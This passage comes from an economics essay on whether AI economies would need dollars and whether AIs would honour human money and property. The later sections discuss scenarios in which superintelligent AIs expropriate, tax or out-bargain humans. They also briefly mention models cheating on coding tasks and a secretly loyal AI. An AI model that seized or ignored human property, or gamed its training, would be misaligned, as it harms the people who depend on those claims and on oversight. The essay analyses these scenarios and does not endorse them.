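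Punishing everyone for one refusal would be reckless in a large economy, so a real ledger would have to penalise only the agent that refused. Xu proposes that agents put up their reputations as collateral for loans. Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, suggests tokens that are tied to a particular agent and lose value or disappear when it misbehaves. Neither would serve as a currency, because one agent's reputation is worth little to another agent as something to hold. But both could make credit safer by giving an agent more to lose.

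A ledger still needs a unit, which could be a kilowatt-hour, an index of compute prices or the dollar. Europeans kept accounts in Charlemagne's pounds even after his currency had vanished. For AIs that deal with each other constantly, credit in such a unit looks more practical than any of the tokens. AIs that meet once and can't check each other's records would need a payment they could use elsewhere, and a claim on compute or reserves would suit them better than raw chip time.

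### The first trader's problem

Most traders accept a currency because they expect to pass it on, whatever backs it. In *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange*, Kiyotaki (1992) argues that acceptance depends more on social convention than on an object's own qualities, though he adds that people won't accept something especially costly to hold. In an earlier model by Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), which goods become money depends on both the goods' properties and what traders believe about one another.

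*A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) describes a simpler version, in which tokens have no use at all. A large number of traders meet in random pairs. Each makes one good and wants goods that others make. The goods spoil immediately, so nobody can save them or pass them on. Some traders start with one token each. A trader that holds a token can't make anything until it has spent it, so accepting a token means giving up the chance to barter for a while.

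Suppose a trader meets a seller whose good it wants. If the trader has only its own good to offer, the chance of a deal is *y*, the chance that the seller wants that good. If it has a token, the chance is π, the share of sellers who accept tokens. When goods cost nothing to make, a trader should therefore accept tokens if π is greater than *y*. If *y* is 5 per cent, more than one seller in twenty must accept them. There are three equilibria, in which no trader gains by changing its behaviour alone: nobody accepts tokens, everybody does, or exactly one seller in twenty does. The third is fragile, because a slight change in the share of sellers who accept tokens would give traders a reason to accept or refuse them.

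If goods are costly to make, the threshold rises to

π > *y* + *rc*/[(1 − *M*)(*u* − *c*)],

where *M* is the share of traders holding a token and *r* measures how much value a trader loses by waiting for its next chance to buy. Take *y* = 5 per cent, *r* = 5 per cent, *M* = one half, and a good that costs 1 to make and is worth 2 to its buyer. The extra term is then 10 percentage points, and tokens need 15 per cent acceptance. AIs would wait so little between trades that the extra term might nearly vanish, which would make a currency easier to start. But if they were good at finding barter partners, *y* would be higher and the threshold would rise with it. At *y* = 90 per cent, even a token that four in five sellers accepted wouldn't be worth having.

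This doesn't explain why anyone would accept the token first. If no seller takes it, π is zero and refusing it is sensible. *Cryptocurrencies, Network Effects, and Switching Costs* (Luther, 2013) describes work by the economist George Selgin on traders who learn from experience. These traders can learn to use a commodity as money because some of them accept it for its own sake from the start, but they never learn to use a worthless token because they never have a reason to try it. Selgin argues that a new unbacked money must start with a link to an established one.

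Backing may matter most when a machine currency is new. An AI could safely accept the first note redeemable in chip time, because it could always use the time. Once other AIs routinely accepted the notes, few holders would bother to redeem them, and the issuer might eventually drop the promise, as the United States did when it stopped redeeming dollars for gold in 1971. Linking the currency to the dollar would also work, and might be easier to arrange.

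### When switching pays

AIs would start with dollars, though, not barter, so a new currency would have to draw them away from the dollar. Dowd and Greenaway (1993) model this choice in *Currency Competition, Network Externalities and Switching Costs*. In their model, a currency becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching has a cost. Luther uses the model to show that people may stick with a money they all agree is worse, because each expects the others to stay. He concluded in 2013 that cryptocurrencies were unlikely to win general acceptance without severe monetary instability or government support.

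An example shows how strong the pull of the old money can be. Suppose a new currency saves an AI 2 per cent on trades with partners who accept it. On all its other trades, the AI has to convert to or from dollars, which costs 3 per cent. If a share *p* of its trade is with accepters, switching saves it

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 per cent

of its total trade. This is positive only when *p* is above 60 per cent. An AI with a million dollars of trade, half of it with accepters, would save $10,000 on that half and lose $15,000 on the other. If everyone switched, it would save $20,000. But the first AI to switch would lose $30,000, so it would wait, and so would all the others.

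The threshold applies to an AI's own trade, not to the whole economy. Fifty AIs that do 80 per cent of their business with one another would each save 1 per cent by switching as a group, even if everybody else stayed with dollars. A machine currency could therefore start in a small group whose members trade mostly with one another, such as chip makers, data centres and power companies. Rupert and colleagues mention models in which one currency circulates locally while another is accepted everywhere, and the dollar could remain the one accepted everywhere.

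An AI could also avoid the choice by holding both currencies, which Luther's version of the model doesn't allow. It would pay accepters in the new currency and everyone else in dollars. If keeping a second balance cost 0.1 per cent of its trade, the new currency would cover that cost once 5 per cent of the AI's trade was with accepters, since saving 2 per cent on that 5 per cent saves 0.1 per cent overall. To avoid paying for conversion, the AI would have to earn roughly as much of each currency as it spent. It could do this by refusing the new currency when it had too much.

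People can also hold two currencies, and in border towns they often do. But Luther's examples of switching costs include altering vending machines, reprinting menus and learning to think in new prices. Software could quote every price in both currencies and update them constantly at almost no cost. It would still need to keep some idle money in each, and someone would have to be ready to exchange one currency for the other.

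The other way past the threshold is to switch together. Twelve European countries did this when they introduced euro notes and coins in 2002, but it took government action, a treaty and years of preparation. AIs could sign a smart contract under which nobody switches until enough of their trading partners have signed to put every signatory above the 60 per cent threshold. Each could lock up a deposit that it would lose by backing out. Signing would then carry little risk, so there would be no reason to wait for others. Luther considers "hyperrational" agents who can work out what everyone else will do and settle on the better money. He dismisses the idea as a guide to human behaviour, but it is more plausible for AIs, particularly copies of one model that could predict one another's choices.

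Some evidence suggests that AI agents can settle on a convention without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. A pair scored points if its choices matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group. Every group settled on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

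Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. Once these agents made up a large enough share of the group, the whole group switched to that letter. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. By analogy, a developer with a few thousand agents committed to a new currency might be able to get a much larger market to adopt it, or might fail.

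However, the agents gave up nothing by changing a letter, and they knew from their instructions that matching would be rewarded. Agents in Krishnan and Imas's market had no such hint and never turned an IOU into money. Ashery and colleagues also used models that are now several generations old, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that AI agents still behave inconsistently in social simulations. The experiment makes it believable that AIs could coordinate on a currency, but it provides little evidence about whether they would if they had to give something up to do so.

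AIs with different goals would also disagree about which currency to choose. One that owned data centres would prefer notes backed by compute, one that owned power stations would prefer notes backed by kilowatt-hours, and whoever issued a new token would want to keep a large share of it. Choosing a letter of the alphabet raises no such disputes. If the AIs couldn't agree on a currency, they would keep using the dollar, which they would all already accept. Even if they did agree, they would still pay the 3 per cent conversion cost on anything they bought from people who wanted dollars.

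## Whether an AI economy could do without the human one

AIs would pay that conversion cost only while they bought things from people. The main objection to the no-dollars claim is that they would have to buy a great deal from people and pay with something people accept. Two superintelligences can settle a chip trade however they like, but a human-owned utility that supplies their electricity needs dollars to pay its staff and taxes. The strength of this objection depends on what AIs would have to buy from people and for how long.

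### The shopping list

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research organisation METR, describes the case in which AIs would buy nothing. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to run power stations, mine high-purity quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to house the chips. It would also need robots to do this work and more robots to repair them.

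Electricity looks like the easiest thing for an AI economy to supply for itself. The economist Anton Korinek points out in UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that electricity is, economically, to machines what food is to people. An AI that owned a solar farm and batteries could go for years without paying a utility, but the panels would eventually wear out, and it would need a factory that makes panels.

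Chips are much harder. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have knowledge of particular machines that is hard to write down. Cotra replies that chip makers can't keep up with demand, so training AIs to do these jobs would be very profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn much of this knowledge by trial and error. Chips last for years, so AIs could stockpile them while they learned.

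### Physical work, land and permission

An AI economy would need the human one most for physical work. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek puts the purely cognitive part of the economy at only 10 to 20 per cent. AIs could begin by directing human workers, which *The Industrial Explosion* estimates could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automated companies hire people through gig platforms and send detailed instructions to their phones, such as which boxes to carry to which loading dock. Those workers would want to be paid in money they could spend on everyday goods such as groceries.

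Robots that worked well could quickly replace human workers. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock in place of a worker earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Lee doubts that robots will be so reliable. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he saw delivery robots that seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked, and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. Making enough robots would also take time. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot factories could double their numbers about once a year. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to 100 million would take more than 13 years, though converted car factories could provide a much larger start.

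In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs would need only thousands of people just before becoming self-sufficient, while Lee expects them to need tens of millions, because someone has to be physically present at each mine and telephone pole. AIs would have to pay these workers in either case, but they would be major users of human money only if they needed as many as Lee expects. At $50,000 a year each, a thousand workers would cost $50 million a year, and twenty million would cost $1 trillion.

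Better technology doesn't remove the need for land or legal permission. An AI can buy a site outright, but if the owner will only lease it, the AI has to pay rent for as long as it uses the site. Governments can also charge for permits and tax property every year, in whatever currency they choose, as long as they can enforce payment.

### Two countries with two currencies

We can think of the AI economy as a country that uses its own tokens at home. Each month it owes the human country $50: $20 for electricity, $15 for chips, $10 for repair work, and $5 for permits and taxes. The recipients all want dollars, which the AI country can't issue.

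It can earn dollars by selling services. If people pay it $30 a month for software and medical advice, it is $20 short. It could borrow the rest, or sell $20 worth of tokens to people who want to spend them on AI services later or hope their price will rise. Its accounts then balance:

$30 from services + $20 from tokens = $50 of imports.

Pricing the services in tokens wouldn't change this. Human customers would first have to buy tokens with dollars, so the AI country would still end up with the dollars.

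A repair worker might also accept tokens directly, as shopkeepers in border towns often accept the neighbouring country's money. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc owned by humans and could offer cash, effort or compute in exchange. An AI economy might therefore need people without needing many dollars. If AI services were valuable enough, people might accept tokens for nearly everything except the $5 that goes to the government.

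Even an AI country that paid for everything in dollars would need to hold very few of them. If it bought $50 at the start of each month and spent it evenly over the month, it would hold $25 on average. Buying dollars daily would reduce that average to about 83 cents, and buying them hourly would reduce it to about 3.5 cents. The country could use dollars for every import and keep its savings in something else.

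If the AI country builds its own power stations, its imports fall to $30, which its sales of services cover without any tokens. When it can make its own chips, imports fall to $15, and when robots take over the repairs, only the $5 for the government is left. If it stops paying that too, it has no use for dollars.

It would then have no reason to sell services for dollars either. The $30 a month from human customers would accumulate, and the AIs would have nothing to spend it on. People would have to offer something else the AIs wanted, or go without the services unless the AIs gave them away.

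### What an hour of human work would be worth

Economists have a standard reason to expect the AI country to keep importing something. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or check 1,000, while a person can make 2 or check 1. The AI is far better at both jobs, but it gives up one check for every design it makes, and the person gives up only half a check.

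If the person spends two hours making 4 designs, the AI can offer 3 checks in exchange. The person comes out one check ahead, because they could have done only 2 in that time. The AI also comes out one check ahead, because it would have had to give up 4 to make the designs itself.

However, the AI can get 2 more designs by running for another 7.2 seconds, which costs a fifth of a cent. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth at most a fifth of a cent to the AI, and the person would have to work at least 500 hours to earn a dollar. If explaining the job and inspecting the results took the AI more than 7.2 seconds, it would lose by hiring the person even if the person worked for free.

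This ceiling depends on the price of compute. If AIs found uses for computing so valuable that an hour of it cost $10,000, the person's hour could be worth up to $20. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) builds a model on this idea in *We Won't be Missed*. In the model, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, wages can't exceed the value of the computing that would replace the worker. They stay above zero, and on average he expects them to be higher than before. But Korinek expects competition to push wages down towards the cost of the machine, and thinks they will probably fall faster than the price of energy, which people need to produce food.

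The two economists agree that labour's share of the economy would shrink, and that share matters more than the wage for the demand for dollars. Restrepo explains why people couldn't preserve their share by specialising. If AIs left one essential job to people, its output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew. That would hold back the whole economy, so AIs would start doing the job too. Ricardo's theory allows for this, since a large enough country can produce both goods and set their relative price. In Restrepo's model, the human share of income eventually approaches zero.

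*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* objects that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and will keep finding ways to specialise. They might, for example, do work that buyers value because a human did it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts higher prices for goods with proof of human origin, and for teaching and mentoring. Such work could keep many people employed, but mostly by one another. When one person pays another to sing at a wedding, no AI needs dollars. AIs would need dollars for such work only if they wanted to buy it themselves.

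### Why nobody pays ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is because we can't talk to them.

Grace argues that ants could do many useful things for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks, or leaving our kitchens when asked. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony of that size could move about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. We can't make this trade because we can't tell the ants what we want, and they may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. AIs can talk to us, so Grace thinks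 the comparison fails in the most important respect.

Her critics reply that communication isn't enough for trade. Someone who could talk to ants would still buy a cleaning robot if it did the job for $4 a day. People can also communicate with dogs to some extent, but instead of bargaining with wolves, they bred animals that work for food and affection. In *Comparative Advantage and AI*, one participant argues that what usually prevents trade is a lack of coordination rather than a difference in power. Another answers that we might wipe out mosquitoes even if we could trade with them.

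Grace concedes that people may at some point be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. But she points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, and that AIs may become very powerful well before they can do everything people do.

Her argument seems right while people still have skills that AIs lack, but weak after that. It also gives little reason to think the trade would be in dollars. We would offer the ants sugar because ants want sugar, and an AI that wanted people to leave a building could offer them a better one.

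### Companies that sell only to each other

In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how an economy could lose its human customers and keep growing, even though it no longer served anyone. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the company stops supplying family cars and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

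In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money or for the other's product, and they could keep expanding without any human buyer.

Alexander doubts that this would happen except by accident. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain should end with a human customer. Every fund should likewise trace back to human investors. He worries that a chain might have a hundred links, each slightly out of line with the one before, until the last company does something no person wants.

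*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a more ordinary way for such loops to form. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can agree on an order at machine speed, while a human sales team needs hours or days to prepare a quote. This can produce a closed loop even if nobody intends it. In Korinek's view, the loop doesn't need human demand to keep going either. His 2018 paper, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats both people and machines as entities that use up resources and supply work, and finds that an economy with only machines in it is possible, though this doesn't tell us how likely one is.

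The steel and robot companies could barter instead of using dollars, since each wants exactly what the other makes. If they did use dollars, the steel company might owe a million dollars for robots and be owed the same amount for steel. They could cancel the two debts, using the dollar as a unit of account without having to move any dollars.

A longer loop would have more use for money, and it might keep using dollars for a long time out of habit, since its companies would have inherited contracts, accounting software and credit lines in dollars. But a new currency would be easiest to adopt in a closed loop, because its members would not need to convert it into dollars. The habit would probably last only until dollars became inconvenient, perhaps because a government froze an account.

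Human owners would tie an AI economy to the human one more strongly than habit would. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons in 2030 and soon dominate production and consumption. They have pledged to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. Such a robot economy could buy and sell nothing outside itself and still need dollars every quarter to pay the dividends.

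### Growing rich in dollars first

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks the ant comparison leaves out that AIs will start inside human markets, under human laws and property rights, and will be able to sign contracts. An AI that cared only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI would earn more, so it would have even less reason to risk a fight. People would own much of the capital at the start and could live on the returns, as pensioners do.

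Barnett also expects most AIs to be only as intelligent as their jobs require, because intelligence uses computing power. The future economy would then contain a few superintelligences, a great many less intelligent AIs, and people. The comparison to two countries would fit this economy less well, since there would be no obvious border where one currency should stop and the other begin.

One common argument for his view is that powerful countries and billionaires already trade with much weaker partners. *AGI and War* replies that this trade happens in a world where people are the most valuable input to production, and that advanced AI would change that. Even if AIs always continued to respect human property, getting rich in dollars could lead them to stop needing dollars.

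Suppose the AI country's sales to people grow to $80 a year while it imports $50. It spends the $30 surplus on power stations, chip factories and robots, and every $100 of these replaces $10 a year of imports. In the second year, imports fall to $47 and the surplus rises to $33. The surplus keeps growing by 10 per cent a year, and imports reach zero in the twelfth year without the AIs stealing anything or breaking a contract. The calculation assumes that people keep buying and are willing to sell the assets, and that the AIs can replace every import with something they can own.

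Automation could also come to fund itself. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them, so automation can undermine its own funding if it cuts wages too quickly. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to fund further automation. If the next stage costs $100 and those savings come to $70, workers still have to supply $30. Once those savings reach $100, automation can continue without workers' money.

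Their model also suggests that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they can see that wages will shrink. By the same logic, AIs that expected to stop needing dollars might start preparing early. But breakaway means only independence from workers. Humans could still own all the machines and the AI, and they might want their profits in dollars.

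The needs for human labour, human-made chips and workers' savings look temporary, even if Lee is right that the first two could last for decades. Rent, dividends and taxes could continue indefinitely, because they depend on who owns things and who makes the rules. Korinek lists a "human reservation" among possible policies, which would reserve some property rights for people. If only humans could own land, for example, even an AI country that made everything for itself would have to pay rent, and its landlords could insist on dollars as long as AIs respected their ownership.

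## Whether AIs would honour the money and property humans hold

A landlord can insist on dollars only while the tenant has some reason to pay. Anything else people might live on once machines do most of the work also depends on someone having a reason to provide it. Bank balances, shares and title deeds are records, and they are useful because whoever has the goods will hand them over to the person named. If AIs ran the farms, factories and power stations, and no court or army could force them to hand over anything, they could ignore all of these records, and people would depend on the AIs choosing to honour them.

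### Why nobody robs Alaska

Assadi expects AIs to keep honouring human claims, provided the law lets AIs own property too, and he doesn't count on their being kind. His example is Alaska, where property other than federal land is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take all of it, and Alaskans couldn't win a war to stop them. Other Americans do care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the bigger obstacle is that people in other states would see that they could lose their own property the same way. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, which would leave less to buy, even for those who took the Alaskans' property.

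On this view, secure property is a convention, like driving on the right, which people keep because they expect others to keep it. The parties don't have to like each other, be equally strong or even trade. So Assadi thinks the convention could protect people who do no work and live on rents and dividends. This is a bolder claim than Salib and Goldstein's (2026). They want to give AIs legal rights so that people and AIs can make many small, mutually beneficial deals. Assadi's argument assumes only that AIs want to keep what they own, whereas theirs, as he points out, assumes that AIs will want to hire people.

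A hypothetical example shows how the deterrent would work. Suppose the strongest AIs own 60 per cent of everything, weaker AIs own 30 per cent and people own 10 per cent, and each group's income is proportional to what it owns. If the strongest AIs take the human share, they own 70 per cent. But if this scares the weaker AIs into hiding their chips and working less, and total income falls by more than about 14 per cent, the strongest AIs end up poorer. If people own only 1 per cent, a fall of less than 2 per cent is enough to wipe out the gain.

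So people might be safer owning little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Dos Capital*. He expects that if humans didn't lose their wealth fast enough, AIs would at some point join forces and take it, as has often happened to wealthy groups with no power.

The argument depends on weaker AIs being frightened if humans lose their property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcast host Daniel Filan doubts that they would be. His reason is that Alaskans do useful work and resemble other Americans, while people in Assadi's future do nothing useful. AIs could stop honouring humans' property but still honour that of everyone who works, so an AI with a job would not feel threatened.

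Assadi answers that newer models will eventually make the AI obsolete, leaving it without a job and living on its savings, as the humans were. An AI that foresees this won't want to set a precedent that those who don't work lose what they own. Even an AI that never expects to become obsolete may employ others that do, and if it robbed the humans, those employees could respond with something like a general strike.

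Filan also objects that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured chips, a benefit that conquering Alaska would not offer. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the chips first, and that small, cheap models may always be best for simple repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would only have to build replacements for the small models they had destroyed.

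Upgrades seem to be a bigger problem for his argument. If an AI can keep replacing its own parts with better ones, it has little in common with a pensioner and less reason to worry about how others treat pensioners. Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too. But engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, and nobody designed the brain that way.

### Who the convention would cover

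The convention of driving on the right works because drivers have only one obvious alternative, whereas AIs deciding whose property to respect would have several. Assadi discusses three of them.

AIs might respect only the property of a single dominant AI. Assadi concedes that his argument fails in that case, because nobody else would be left to be frightened by the robbery of humans. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects progress to be gradual. His reasoning relies on *r*, a number from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that measures how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. AIs that improve their own software could set off an explosion of progress if *r* is above 1, but the improvement fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi gives roughly even odds that *r* has been above 1 recently. But developers were also adding chips and data over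 those years, whereas in a sudden explosion the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all the data themselves. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

He also expects AIs to acquire abilities unevenly, so they will have to work alongside people, under human laws, for a good while. As evidence, he noted at the start of 2026 that AIs able to solve olympiad mathematics still struggled to book a flight. That example quickly became outdated. The faster such gaps close, the less time AIs will have to accumulate property under human law and come to depend on it.

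AIs might instead respect only the property of those who can coordinate as well as they do. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man could study Amazon's corporate structure for ten years without understanding it, yet Amazon leaves his cart alone because both grew up under the same law. Filan points out that people eat pigs even though pigs have some grasp of not wanting to die. Assadi says that animals don't follow the rule against killing either. He adds that most people who eat pork have never imagined that something might one day treat them as they treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming.

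The remaining possibility is that AIs respect property only when its owner is an AI. Assadi doubts that they would divide the world into AIs and humans. Most divisions in a population never lead to war, and AIs might side with mixed groups of people and AIs, or against other AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights would be the surest way to make "AIs against humans" a natural division, and mentions that Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French there in 1804, after a slave revolt.

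### The man who takes eggs from his hen

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to adopt a convention of respecting one another's property but not humans' property. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief, and you would go on doing business with him. In the same way, one AI could watch another take a person's house without fearing for its own property. Two AIs dividing up the world would have to agree on what belonged to each of them, but they could do so without agreeing that most of it belonged to people who couldn't do much to defend it.

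Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. It is easy to predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say when the arrangement would break down or what would replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world where AIs do everything and people own everything would be just as unstable.

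The hen's owner doesn't alarm his neighbours because none of them could become a hen. An AI could become obsolete, so how much it should worry about other AIs robbing humans depends on why it thinks they did it. Every ageing AI is in danger if the robbers took the property because its owners were useless, but no AI is if they took it because its owners were human. The robbers would have every reason to say they did it because the owners were human, and AIs that could inspect one another's minds might be able to confirm this.

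People have long honoured property rights within their own group while denying them to others. Slaveholders in Virginia carefully respected each other's land and contracts while treating other people as property, and their courts and markets worked well enough for them.

Human property would be harder to separate from AI property if the two were thoroughly mixed. Suppose a power company had a thousand AI shareholders and a thousand human ones, had borrowed from both groups, and leased its land from a trust that paid both. Anyone who wanted to cancel only the human claims would have to work out who would bear the losses, and some would fall on AIs. But if AIs kept their own register of who owned what, with debts stated in their own currency, they could drop the human claims without changing any entry in it.

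Filan also worries that a single robbery might start a collapse, because the other AIs would then have less reason to hold back. Even if AIs never gain from robbery, each might have, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of trying it anyway. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries would be 63 per cent. Assadi answers that AIs might police each other to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

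Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks that investors and commentators who expect shares in AI companies to be worth whole galaxies one day put too much faith in ownership. Property rights, he writes, are entries in government databases, and a state or other power has always had to back them with force. He asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that can either use the universe as it likes or hand it to humans, do whatever they ask and perhaps wait for them to replace it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, compares a legal claim on a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

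Assadi's argument doesn't address another of Lermen's points, that a superintelligence could persuade people to sign away their property without ever breaking the law. Conventions against theft don't protect anyone from a bad bargain, and Anthropic's employees didn't notice when a weaker agent sold their things for less. Over many years, a large enough gap in bargaining skill could transfer as much property as a robbery would, without frightening any AI that could bargain as well as the buyer.

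### AIs that follow company rules

In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander replied that AIs might not be free to decide for themselves whether to honour human property. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AIs end up with goals their makers never intended. But he thinks there is also a strong possibility that they will keep following a written specification from the company that trains them, as he says they roughly do now. It would contain the kind of instructions a good remote worker gets, such as to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some corporate board. An AI that obeyed the law would honour deeds and debts without needing any view about property.

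Alexander suggests two reasons money could then stay valuable. The executives and officials in charge would be rich and have an interest in keeping the present order, and nobody would have time to replace it during such a rapid change.

Other commenters disputed both parts of this. One said that today's models haven't really absorbed their rules, because they still cheat on programming tasks. Another replied that they cheat because training rewarded it, which is easier to fix. Lermen thinks rules written for chatbots will be mostly irrelevant to a superintelligence. Commenters also argued at length about whether a chief executive could secretly train an AI to serve him alone. Alexander thinks this would be very hard, since the executive would need help from his alignment staff and would have to hide it from the government. Someone then asked whether it would be as hard for the whole company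 to secretly train an AI to serve the company over everyone else.

If Alexander is right, people would decide whether AIs honour human money, and they might decide against it. A government that controlled superintelligent AIs could cancel debts or seize land more easily than any government before it. In a passage that Alexander quotes from *AI 2027*, a scenario he recommends, billionaires become trillionaires, but their wealth no longer buys the most power, and they rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

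A benevolent AI might not keep the present distribution of wealth either. Lermen sees no reason why it would preserve whatever people owned on the day it took over. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander allows that AI might change things so much that normal property relations lose all meaning. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on the same blog, he calls futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything "a tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty.

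### A predator that thinks ahead

Even an AI that obeys nobody and fears no other AI might refrain from robbing people if robbery made them less productive. The economist Thompson models this with his superintelligence that needs zinc. The superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and can either buy the zinc from the people who produce it or steal it.

The superintelligence trades rather than steals as long as people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then considers three worse situations in which people can no longer punish theft.

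*Rival superintelligences.* People can't punish the local superintelligence, but they can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If it steals everything, they leave, and it gets less from then on. It may do better to skim, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gains by stealing everything once, *T* what it gains each year by skimming, *s* what it can still get each year after people have left, and δ the value it puts on next year's zinc relative to this year's. It skims if

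δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 50 and *s* = 20, it skims if δ is at least 0.625. If δ is 0.9, skimming for ever is worth 500 and stealing is worth 280. If δ is 0.5, skimming is worth 100 and stealing is worth 120.

If the superintelligence is a monopolist, people have nowhere else to go. But they won't mine much zinc if they expect to lose it all, so the superintelligence taxes them and leaves them enough to keep them working. The formula is the same, except that *s* is now what the superintelligence can take from people who mine little because they expect to lose everything.

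If the superintelligence has only one chance to take from people, it has no stake in future years. People know this, so they produce only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and otherwise it will ignore people. Thompson borrows the idea from research on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

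In Thompson's model, people's bargaining position gets worse from each situation to the next. He says their welfare does too, but his payoffs don't quite support this. A patient superintelligence takes the same amount from people whether it skims or taxes, although people who can't leave lose more if it turns out to be impatient. In the last situation, a patient superintelligence pays the full price, which is the best result for people anywhere in the model. That result depends on the assumption that the superintelligence can't take its payment back once it has the zinc.

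Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But one that expected people or a rival to shut it down next month would be impatient. People could also avoid the worst outcome and still be badly off, since Thompson acknowledges that his monopolist could just as well be a slave owner who feeds and educates its slaves because they then produce more.

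A larger gap is that the model protects people only while they make something the superintelligence wants. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage here, but that may leave an hour of human work worth a fraction of a cent. If a superintelligence needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, he suggests that they could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they would pay with.

Even a useful population would be protected only by its future output. A working miner is safe because of the zinc they could withhold next year, but a retired miner living on a bond has none to withhold. Thompson's argument therefore applies most strongly to workers and least to savers, while Assadi's is meant to cover savers as well. A superintelligence that taxed people would not need dollars either. If it demanded tax in its own tokens, people would have to earn them, much as Malagasy farmers had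 to earn General Gallieni's francs.

### What conquerors took

Both sides appeal to history, often to the same conquests. Lermen asks why the Spanish, with their military advantage, would not simply have taken the Aztecs' gold, which they did. But Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility and that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Some Indian princes, such as the rulers of Hyderabad, kept their property throughout British rule and lost it only in 1948. Assadi also said the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead, as Thompson's monopolist would.

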